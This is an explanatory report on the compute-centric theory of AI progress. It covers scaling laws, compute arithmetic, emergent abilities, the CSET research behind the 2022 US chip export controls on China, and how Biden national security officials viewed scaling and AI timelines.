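# The compute-centric theory of AI progress among Biden national security officials

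## What does it mean to say that computing power drives AI progress?

The compute-centric theory of AI progress is the view that growth in computing power, or "compute", is the main driver of what AI systems can do, so that whoever controls compute shapes who leads in AI. A small group on President Joe Biden's national security staff brought this view to the White House in 2021, and in October 2022 the administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The group included Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations who became a White House special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan said that a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" and the release of the language model GPT-3 that same year had convinced him and his colleagues. The theory makes much broader claims than these two technical results,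 which concerned one kind of software.

### Training, inference and chips

Most of the recent progress in AI has come from neural networks. A neural network is a long series of calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the process of setting these parameters. To train a language model, engineers feed it text and have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). A program compares the predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that would have improved the predictions. After billions of predictions, the engineers stop changing the parameters. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

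The arithmetic in neural networks is simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but there is an enormous amount of it, and much of it can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on screens, also suit this work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the current era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began to train networks on GPUs. Today's AI chips sit in data centres, and a large training run links thousands of them. AI also depends on algorithms and data, which Buchanan grouped with computing power as the "AI triad" in a 2020 paper for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

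### Counting the operations

The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that impressed Buchanan, use a rule of thumb that needs only two facts about a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token of training. When the model makes a guess, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds another four.

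*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its own estimate of the computation used to train GPT-3. It multiplies the model's 174.6 billion parameters by its 300 billion training tokens, then by six, to get 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations a second would take about ten years to do that many. The estimate leaves out the step that relates each token to the others around it, which typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

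Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or about 350 billion operations for each token that GPT-3 reads or writes. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total grows with use. After about 900 billion tokens, GPT-3 would have used as much compute for inference as it did for training. A country that loses access to AI chips therefore has trouble serving models to users as well as building them.

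According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a research group's dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers use more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together these roughly account for the fivefold growth. The largest known run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Outsiders have to estimate some of the recent figures because developers do not always publish them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, left out the training compute,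 citing competition and safety.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues studied what a developer gains from all this arithmetic. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and measured each model's prediction error, which researchers call loss, on text outside its training data. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always assigned a probability of 1 to the correct token would have a loss of zero.

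The error fell along a smooth curve. With plenty of data, and a model of the right size for the budget, it followed a power law:

error = (constant ÷ compute)^0.05

The exponent is small, so the gains are small too:

| Compute multiplied by | Prediction error falls by about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Suppose a model's error is 2.0, meaning it typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Ten times the compute lowers the error to 1.78 and raises the probability to about 16.8%. By ordinary standards that is a small improvement for so much more compute, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that returns diminish with scale. The regularity of the relation impressed readers, since it held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute. Design details hardly mattered in comparison. When the researchers varied a network's depth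 and width but kept its size fixed, the error changed by only a few percent.

This last result covers only variations on a single design, the transformer, and a new design can shift the whole curve. The transformer itself did so, and Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

The curve also worked as a forecast. Brown and colleagues extended it by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw only a slight departure from the line, if any. For GPT-4, OpenAI's engineers fitted a curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute and predicted its final error shortly after training began. The prediction was highly accurate. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training a large model usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months. A developer who can forecast the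 result will raise that money more easily, so compute has driven progress partly because its effects were predictable enough to invest in.

No power law of this kind can continue for ever, because human language is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its error below a certain floor. Many later versions of the formula add a constant for that floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one experimental setting to another. The 2020 formulas also had a flaw that Kaplan and colleagues noticed themselves. The recommended amount of data grew so slowly with compute that, past a certain point, the formulas predicted a lower error than that much data could support. The researchers estimated that point at around 9 × 10²³ operations, less than three times the compute used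 to train GPT-3, though they said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) offered a better rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data, while the new rule was to increase each about 3.2 times. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model from the AI company DeepMind. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to Gopher's 300 billion. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice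 exam in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher. Because it was smaller, it also took far less compute to run.

This result is evidence both for and against the compute-centric theory. It corrected the training recipe, which kept scaling effective. But both models used the same amount of compute, and all of the improvement came from knowing better how to use it.

### From lower error to new abilities

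The scaling law describes a model's prediction error, but people want models that can write software or plan an experiment, and the law does not include those abilities. Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem in their own discussion. They wrote that smooth economic growth does not show which technologies lie behind it, and that a smooth fall in error could similarly hide qualitative changes in what a model can do.

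*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) turned that remark into a warning. The group, which included Kaplan, worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and wrote the paper partly for policymakers. It came out eight months before the chip controls. Its plainest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time, but the 13-billion-parameter version did so 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model reached 60%. The paper compares forecasting model performance to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any single day.

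*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) named such abilities "emergent", meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted them. Some researchers have called these jumps a mirage, and scoring does explain part of them. An exam that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make gradual gains look sudden. A model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time will solve about one problem in a thousand; at 90% per step, it will solve about one in three. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that finer scoring smooths out some of the jumps but not others.

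*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which offers the best count available, reanalysed existing data and found that abilities closely followed a simple linear law in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It found that models with the same error had similar abilities even when they differed in size, amount of training data or architecture, as long as the mix of training data stayed the same. But the relationship between error and ability still varied greatly from task to task, and on some tasks ability did not always improve as error fell.

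OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 fits this mixed picture. Its engineers used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. Most of the predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that pattern. So more compute has tended to improve performance across many tasks taken together, but this trend is a weak guide to whether the next model will be able to do a particular dangerous thing, which is what a security official is likely to ask.

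The scaling law relates error to operations, so predicting when a given ability will appear requires separate assumptions about how fast companies will buy chips and how low the error must go first.

### Five claims in one theory

The compute-centric theory thus needs a good deal more than the scaling laws can supply. It comes apart into five claims, any of which could be true while another is false:

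1. Growth in compute has been the main driver of AI progress so far.
2. More compute will go on producing more capable AI.
3. A government can control who gets large amounts of compute.
4. A lead in frontier models gives a country national power.
5. The decisive gains from AI will come soon, within a few years.

The evidence so far is mostly about past progress. Epoch AI concludes that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale", which seems fair if one keeps Chinchilla in mind. Whether compute will continue to produce gains is an extrapolation, and the trend to extrapolate has changed since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that developers now widely use extra compute at inference, for instance by letting a model work longer on a problem before it answers. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first of these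 "reasoning" models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the technique. Believers in compute can point out that the technique uses a lot of it, though sceptics can reply that somebody had to invent the technique. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also raises a practical concern for governments, which is that the shift to inference may be undermining the assumptions behind using training compute as the yardstick in major AI rules.

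Whether governments can control compute depends on the industry that makes and uses it. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons to think they can. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, which makes them hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them far more easily than anyone can stop the copying of data, algorithms or finished models. Computing operations are easy to count, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. All of this could hold even if scaling stopped working, but control over compute would then matter much less. Sastry and colleagues also caution that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do.

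National power depends on what a country does with its models. Buchanan compares this to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany learned to use to devastating effect in the Second. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in compute "buys us time", but the lead is of no use if the government wastes that time.

The claim about timing has the least to do with the scaling laws. Someone could accept every other claim on the list and still expect the decisive gains to take decades.

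## Where did the idea come from before 2021?

Two short texts from 2018 and 2019 provided a large part of the scientific case for the theory. Both were written for AI researchers, and neither mentions China or export controls. The policy took shape at CSET, where a few analysts asked which part of AI a government could keep from a rival. They settled on chips, and especially the machines that make them.

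### A chart and an essay

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) estimated how many operations it took to train the best-known AI systems. From 1959 to 2012, the number doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at roughly that pace. After 2012, it doubled every 3.4 months and grew 300,000-fold. Better chips explained some of this growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

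Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez named algorithms, data and compute as the three inputs to AI progress, the same three as in Buchanan's 2020 "triad". Amodei and Hernandez charted compute partly because they could count it, whereas progress in algorithms and data is hard to track. That is a good reason to chart compute, but it is no evidence that compute matters more than the other two. They were careful on this point and listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.) GPT-3, a much larger transformer, took 3,640, or about forty thousand times as much.

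They expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. They suggested that governments pay for more academic research and start work on safety and misuse.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay, reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton made the bolder claim that 70 years of AI research had repeatedly taught the same lesson. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses more computation overtakes them. In chess, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game lost out to deep search on special hardware, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. The essay argues from historical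 examples, all of which support its claim, and contains no measurements. It also advises researchers on which algorithms to work on, since search and learning are algorithms too.

Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation, which gives anyone who waits a few years far more of it. Something that becomes cheap and plentiful everywhere would seem hard for a government to withhold from a rival. To base a policy of holding a rival back on Sutton's lesson, somebody had to show that the right kind of computing power was scarce.

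### CSET looks for something to control

CSET opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. In a letter dated 10 January, it answered the Commerce Department's request for comments on export controls on emerging technologies. CSET described a project on AI exports already under way and warned of the risks if democracies lost their lead.

By the end of that year CSET had a candidate in photolithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Saif Khan picked it out after going through the supply chain for AI chips in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019). Dutch and Japanese companies dominated the market for photolithography machines. Khan judged that China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive industry of its own within a decade, because it lacked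 the skilled labour, the technology was extremely complex and the incumbents were far ahead.

Two CSET reports from February 2020 built on this work. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020) proposed ten initiatives through which the United States and its allies could promote a "democratic way of AI". Its co-authors included Tarun Chhabra, who would soon run technology policy on Biden's National Security Council. The third initiative, "Exploit hardware chokepoints", called on Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan on export controls for chipmaking equipment and, if those controls went ahead, to agree with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling advanced AI chips to China. Chips were China's largest import, worth more than $260 billion a year, half as much again as its oil imports. The other nine initiatives covered subjects such as shared datasets, privacy technology,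 common standards and investment screening, and the report as a whole centred on alliances.

*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) was more specific about the order of controls, recommending that restrictions on chipmaking equipment come before restrictions on chips. Carrick Flynn thought AI chips themselves were "not yet a promising target". He argued that if the United States cut off chips first, China would invest in chip factories, replace the imports and erode the advantage that made the controls possible.

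*AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) lays out the reasoning most plainly. The US government wanted to slow the spread of AI technology with security uses. General-purpose software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for export controls, so attention "naturally falls" on hardware. This argument requires that compute be necessary for advanced AI and possible to control, but not that it be the main cause of progress. The case for controls could therefore hold even if there were considerable doubt about scaling.

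Khan then addressed the objection that China could make do with older chips. Khan (2020) multiplied two cost advantages in *Why AI Chips Matter*. Chips from the newest factories were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology, over a typical three-year life. Chips designed for AI were another 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary processors. A country with neither advantage would pay 100 to 10,000 times as much for the same training run, which makes the run unaffordable in practice.

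A Chinese company could, however, avoid the second penalty by designing its own AI chip and having it made in an older Chinese factory. It would then face only the first, a tenfold cost, which is a severe handicap for a business but one a determined state might bear for a while. The handicap grows only if the leading factories keep improving while China's do not, which is presumably why Khan and his colleagues cared so much about the tools.

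### Keep selling the chips

The fullest version of the plan appeared in April 2020 in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a paper that CSET published with the Brookings Institution. Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China should keep buying its best chips abroad. China planned to spend $150 billion over ten years to end that dependence, and its top chipmaker, SMIC, received subsidies worth more than 40% of its revenue. But equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of a chip factory, and companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the equipment market, compared with about 2% for China.

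Khan and Flynn wanted the three governments to normally deny export licences for the advanced equipment their countries dominated. Their top priority was photolithography machines that could print transistors of 45 nanometres or less, a technology that had reached mass production in 2007. They estimated that as China's existing machines gradually wore out, its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after an adjustment that gives more weight to advanced chips. They expected the equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because world demand for chips would stay the same and factories elsewhere would buy the machines.

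Khan and Flynn still wanted the democracies to keep selling finished chips to China for peaceful commercial use, but not to its military or surveillance apparatus. A Chinese company that can buy a good foreign chip has less reason to buy a worse domestic one. The sales would also give democracies leverage over Beijing that they could later use, for example, on human rights.

This differs considerably from the controls of October 2022, which covered the most advanced AI chips as well as the tools. The stated reasons also differ from those later associated with the policy. Khan and Flynn listed AI alongside hypersonic and nuclear weapons, autonomous drones, cryptography and surveillance, and their argument doesn't depend on very powerful AI arriving soon. The programme would take effect as machines wore out, and Khan hoped it would hold China back for "at least a decade", so it suits someone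 who expects a long contest.

### One author, two versions

Buchanan's two pieces followed in the summer of 2020. They share a framework and even an example, but leave rather different impressions.

The triad paper is a primer for officials that starts from one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan told his readers that those 13 words held everything they needed to know. Computer scientists had long used this threefold division, and he did not claim to have invented it. He added the question of what it meant for national security. He was fairly even-handed about the three inputs, arguing that their ranking changes over time, so a government should not assume that the most important input today will remain so.

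He added that each input calls for different policies, so an official who ranks them wrongly will spend money and diplomatic effort on the wrong thing. Better algorithms come from talented people, so an official who puts algorithms first will care about universities and visas. One who puts data first will consider who may collect and share it. One who puts compute first will focus on chips, and therefore on industrial policy and export controls. Buchanan thought chip export controls could help for some years but might also push China to build its own chip industry.

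The primer's treatment of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, suggests that it was far from a manifesto for compute. Buchanan used the machine as an example of the older kind of AI, in which people write expert knowledge into the program, and noted how much it owed to chess grandmasters. Sutton had used it to illustrate the triumph of computation over expert knowledge, and someone who wanted to persuade officials that compute decides everything would surely have done the same. Both had a point, since Deep Blue combined advice from grandmasters with an enormous search.

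Buchanan (2020) made a firmer version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, in an article titled *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* and subtitled "Computing Power, Not Data, Is the Secret to Tech Dominance". He argued that policymakers gave enormous attention to data and algorithms but treated compute as a boring commodity. He repeated OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure and added that a phone battery that lasted a day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018 if it had improved at the same rate.

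The triad paper attributes GPT-3's success to all three inputs together: almost a trillion words of text, which OpenAI's engineers then filtered, a clever algorithm, and days of work on powerful computers. In the magazine piece, Buchanan wrote that the data and the algorithm "would have been useless" without the computing power. This is true, but the other two inputs were also necessary, since no quantity of chips would have produced GPT-3 without text to learn from. The need for computing power therefore doesn't show that it was the most important input.

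Buchanan's better argument in the article is that compute gave America and its allies leverage. China did well in data and algorithms but fell behind in compute. It still imported 84% of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced inside the country. New chip factories cost more than $20 billion, and under Moore's lesser-known "second law" the cost of building one doubles every four years, so few companies could stay in the business. Sutton's essay did not discuss this scarcity. Transistors had become cheaper for decades, but the factories that made the best ones had become too expensive for almost anyone to build. By this argument, compute deserved attention because it was the input in which America and its allies were ahead and could stay ahead. The argument does not depend on compute driving AI progress more than ideas do.

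Buchanan presented both chip controls and equipment controls as options, which went further than Flynn had. He also included the caveats, more briefly, that controls might have diminishing returns and that a lack of Western competition could help China build its industry in the long run. Like Khan and Flynn, he thought equipment was the most promising target. He wrote that policymakers had "a window in which to act" and that it was probably closing. He was referring to China's progress in making chips, and he made no forecast about when AI would become dangerous or decisive.

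### The commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, gave these ideas an official outlet. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to the law firm MassPoint, the commission urged the government in one of its reports to adopt export controls, alone and with allies, to "protect specific U.S. and allied AI hardware advantages", especially in chipmaking equipment.

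The commission's final report of March 2021 turned this into a numerical goal, recommending that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also recommended that Washington align its export licensing with the Netherlands and Japan and deny licenses by default for the most advanced photolithography tools. Chris McGuire, who worked on the report, later joined Biden's National Security Council staff. At about the same time as the report, CSET restated its case in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which paired "protect" policies, to keep China dependent on imported chips, with "promote" policies, to strengthen the industry in allied countries.

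The commission gave the programme a standing that no think tank could have given it. But the commission's agreement with CSET is only limited evidence that the programme was right. Matheny was both a commissioner and CSET's director, so the two bodies did not reach the same answer independently.

### The case against, from the same building

In January 2022, nine months before the chip controls, CSET published *AI and Compute*, a brief that took its title from an OpenAI analysis. Lohn and Musser (2022) doubted that the growth in compute OpenAI had described could continue, but they accepted that compute had contributed more than algorithms to past progress. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the AI boom, to a twenty-fifth of the original amount, while the compute used for the largest systems grew 300,000-fold.

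Their method was simple. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser took the price of renting Google's AI chips, about $450 for a petaflop/s-day, and extended the 3.4-month doubling. The cost of the largest training run then climbed past one famous project after another:

| Cost of the largest training run on the old trend | Date |
|---|---|
| Over $450 million | End of 2021 |
| The National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
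| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy (about $450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper chips would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated, generously, that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They saw a third obstacle in the traffic between chips, because the largest models no longer fitted on one processor. Each copy of one recent model had to be spread across 280.

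They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms and on work tailored to particular problems. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. They advised the government to put talent first, through education and more visas for AI researchers, and to worry less about outspending rivals on compute.

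On the arithmetic they were right. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, comes to about 6 million petaflop/s-days on Epoch AI's estimate. The old trend called for a run of that size in about September 2022. By July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, it called for one almost a thousand times larger. (The trend was probably too steep to begin with. A later count that took in more models found a doubling time of nearly six months for the decade to 2022.)

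The slowdown was much milder than they expected. A doubling every 3.4 months means growth of more than elevenfold a year, and the growth since 2020, at fivefold a year, is still very fast. Developers also kept using more chips despite the traffic between them. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for 33% and better chips for 27%.

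In the brief, Lohn and Musser imagined GPT-4 as a model with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 and estimated that training it would take 7,600 GPUs a year and cost about $200 million. They suggested that OpenAI had been slow to produce GPT-4 because it had turned to adapting GPT-3 into products. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of GPUs at about 25,000, which could do the same amount of computing in under four months. Lohn and Musser's estimate of the computing required may therefore have been quite close, but they were wrong to suggest that OpenAI's attention had moved elsewhere.

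The compute-centric theory's critics at CSET correctly predicted the end of one trend but drew too large a conclusion from it. An official who read their brief in January 2022 and decided that compute would soon matter less would have been poorly prepared a year later. The critics' warning about cost was still sound, and the Chinchilla result a few months after the brief supported their confidence in better algorithms.

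Lohn and Musser held to their view for some time, and CSET kept publishing their work. Musser, Gelles and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about how much compute mattered to their work. CSET then held an event, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, and cited the survey as part of its growing body of research questioning the prevailing view that compute was both the main bottleneck and a convenient policy lever. CSET's later paper *Scaling AI* pointed to sharply diminishing returns. Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%.

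### Who paid, and does it matter?

CSET began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many in the movement believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that preventing one is among the most valuable things anyone can do.

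Critics link this money to the later policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy's grants supported a network of AI advisers in Washington, and quoted people who feared the network was drawing attention away from present dangers and toward speculative ones. Applied to the chip controls, the charge is that a movement preoccupied with runaway AI paid for the research, the researchers went into government, and the controls followed.

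Parts of this are true. Open Philanthropy did fund the centre, and Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan all went from CSET to jobs in the Biden administration. The circles overlapped before that, too. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) reviewed the tools the US government could use to shape AI. The paper came out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an intellectual home of the movement. Khan was a co-author, and the acknowledgements include Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

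The most defensible form of the critics' case seems to be that a funder can also shape policy by choosing which questions get answered, without dictating any conclusions. CSET announced that it would spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. With a different founding grant, the same analysts might have spent 2019 on biotechnology, and there might have been no detailed plan for chipmaking tools ready when Biden took office.

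The documents give much less support to the idea that effective altruists' fears about AI produced the policy. Those fears hardly appear in the CSET chip papers, which base their case on weapons, surveillance and industrial strength, and would have made sense to a China hawk who had never heard of effective altruism. People close to the movement also disagreed about compute. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the movement's online forum, reports the view of Ben Garfinkel, another co-author of the Oxford paper, that if huge increases in compute had driven recent progress, that pace could not last. Lohn and Musser made much the same argument at a centre that Open Philanthropy had funded.

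None of this excludes private influence, which would leave little trace in published papers. Showing that the grant led to the controls would require evidence from inside the government in 2021 and 2022, such as memos, drafts or testimony from people who opposed the decision. The published record gives at least one substantive reason to doubt the link. Flynn had advised against controlling AI chips before the tools, and he and Khan had wanted to keep selling chips to Chinese companies for civilian use. In October 2022 the administration restricted the chips and the tools on the same day.

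## What did officials believe about scaling and about when powerful AI would arrive?

The officials who brought the compute-centric theory into government have spoken much more confidently about computing power than about dates. They recall expecting AI to keep improving as developers used more compute. Some also said in 2025 how soon they expect AI to transform warfare or the economy, but that was more than two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and changed most people's ideas about AI. It is harder to establish what they expected when they drew up the chip controls, before ChatGPT's release.

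### The people

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, ran the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. The officials who held the compute-centric view worked there or in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on conversations with more than two dozen current and former officials, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire had all joined the administration by 2021. Buchanan added Teddy Collins to the group in his interview with ChinaTalk.

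Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security and later became a deputy assistant to the president. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the chip controls and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. Buchanan held several White House jobs, including special adviser on AI.

McGuire was a career civil servant who had worked on nuclear arms control and negotiated with Russia. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said he had changed fields because he thought emerging technology would be to this century what nuclear technology was to the last. He started in the science office, then spent almost three years at the NSC and became deputy senior director for technology and national security.

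Buchanan recalled that only a small group in the White House cared about AI in 2021 and 2022, when Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of the attention there, and that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope". He also recalled that when he made a point in one meeting, a colleague replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but everyone else there was dealing with practice.

### More compute, better AI

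McGuire said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the Biden team had a theory in 2021 and 2022 that the scaling laws would hold, making AI far more powerful and computing power far more important. Some of the team were "100% convinced", he said, while others, possibly including himself, considered it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". He said they all thought export controls would be worth imposing whether or not the theory proved right.

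If McGuire is right about that, an official's support for the controls doesn't show how firmly he believed in scaling, because someone who gave the theory even odds could have backed them as well as someone who was certain of it.

Buchanan was one of the officials who believed the theory. He told ChinaTalk that he had concluded between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was "the fulcrum". In 2021, he said, he had hypotheses that he "believed were sound but couldn't prove to anyone". His view is the best documented because he published it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, before he took office. "Fulcrum" sounds more settled than the primer he wrote in the summer of 2020, in which he warned officials that the most important input to AI could change.

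In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said that the development of language models, and views on where it was heading, had been "a big focus" when the controls took effect. He did not mention the scaling laws by name, but he expressed much the same idea when he described the problem of getting people to think a year or two ahead on an "exponential curve".

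The evidence about Khan, Collins and Matheny is mostly second-hand. Buchanan named Khan and Collins among colleagues who shared his convictions about computing power. In his papers for CSET, Khan argued that a country needs the newest chips to develop advanced AI at a bearable cost. He could have believed this without believing that more chips would keep making AI better. Buchanan recalled Matheny asking, "Okay, we found this one. How many other things like this are out there?" The question suggests that Matheny saw chips as an exceptionally good point of leverage over China, but it is little evidence of what he thought about scaling.

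In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in mid-2025, Sullivan described what he called the original impetus for the controls. He reasoned that advanced chips are an input to military and intelligence advantage, that China is a serious competitor, and that the United States should not supply an input China could use against it. This argument covers weapons design as well as AI. He said language models then affected this calculation and made officials "think differently" about which technologies to restrict.

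McGuire and Chhabra say that expectations about AI were part of the case for the controls from the start, while Sullivan seems to say that language models became a consideration later and strengthened a case he already accepted. Both accounts may be accurate. The staff could have wanted the controls because of scaling, and Sullivan, who told The Cognitive Revolution that he is not a technical expert on chips or AI, could have approved them for a simpler reason.

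### From scaling to speed

McGuire said that if the scaling laws held, AI would get "really good really fast", and a system that seemed only okay might soon be extremely good.

To conclude this from the scaling laws, an official had to assume how fast compute would grow. An official in 2021 who took the rate from OpenAI's 2018 analysis, more than elevenfold a year, would have expected prediction error to fall by about 11.5% a year on Kaplan and his colleagues' curve. At the fivefold yearly growth since 2020, it would fall by about 8% a year and take almost nine years to halve. By themselves, those gains look steady rather than explosive. To expect a great leap within a few years, an official also had to believe that modest reductions in error would bring large new abilities, as they had when GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers. McGuire and his colleagues may well have believed that too,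 and it was a sensible reading of the evidence, but McGuire did not say when those abilities would arrive.

McGuire's worries also did not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He said that a model that could think as well as humans "even at niche tasks" would be extraordinarily valuable for national security, and gave military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and hacking as examples. Fearing that China will automate its cyberattacks requires a far more modest forecast than expecting AGI.

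Of the officials who have discussed AGI, Sullivan has explained his view most fully. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, asked him how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI is close. Sullivan answered that transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that governments had to make policy on that basis. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain to come by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about it. He said that as national security adviser he had consulted the heads of the leading AI companies, as well as investors, academics and technologists who were sceptical of AI.

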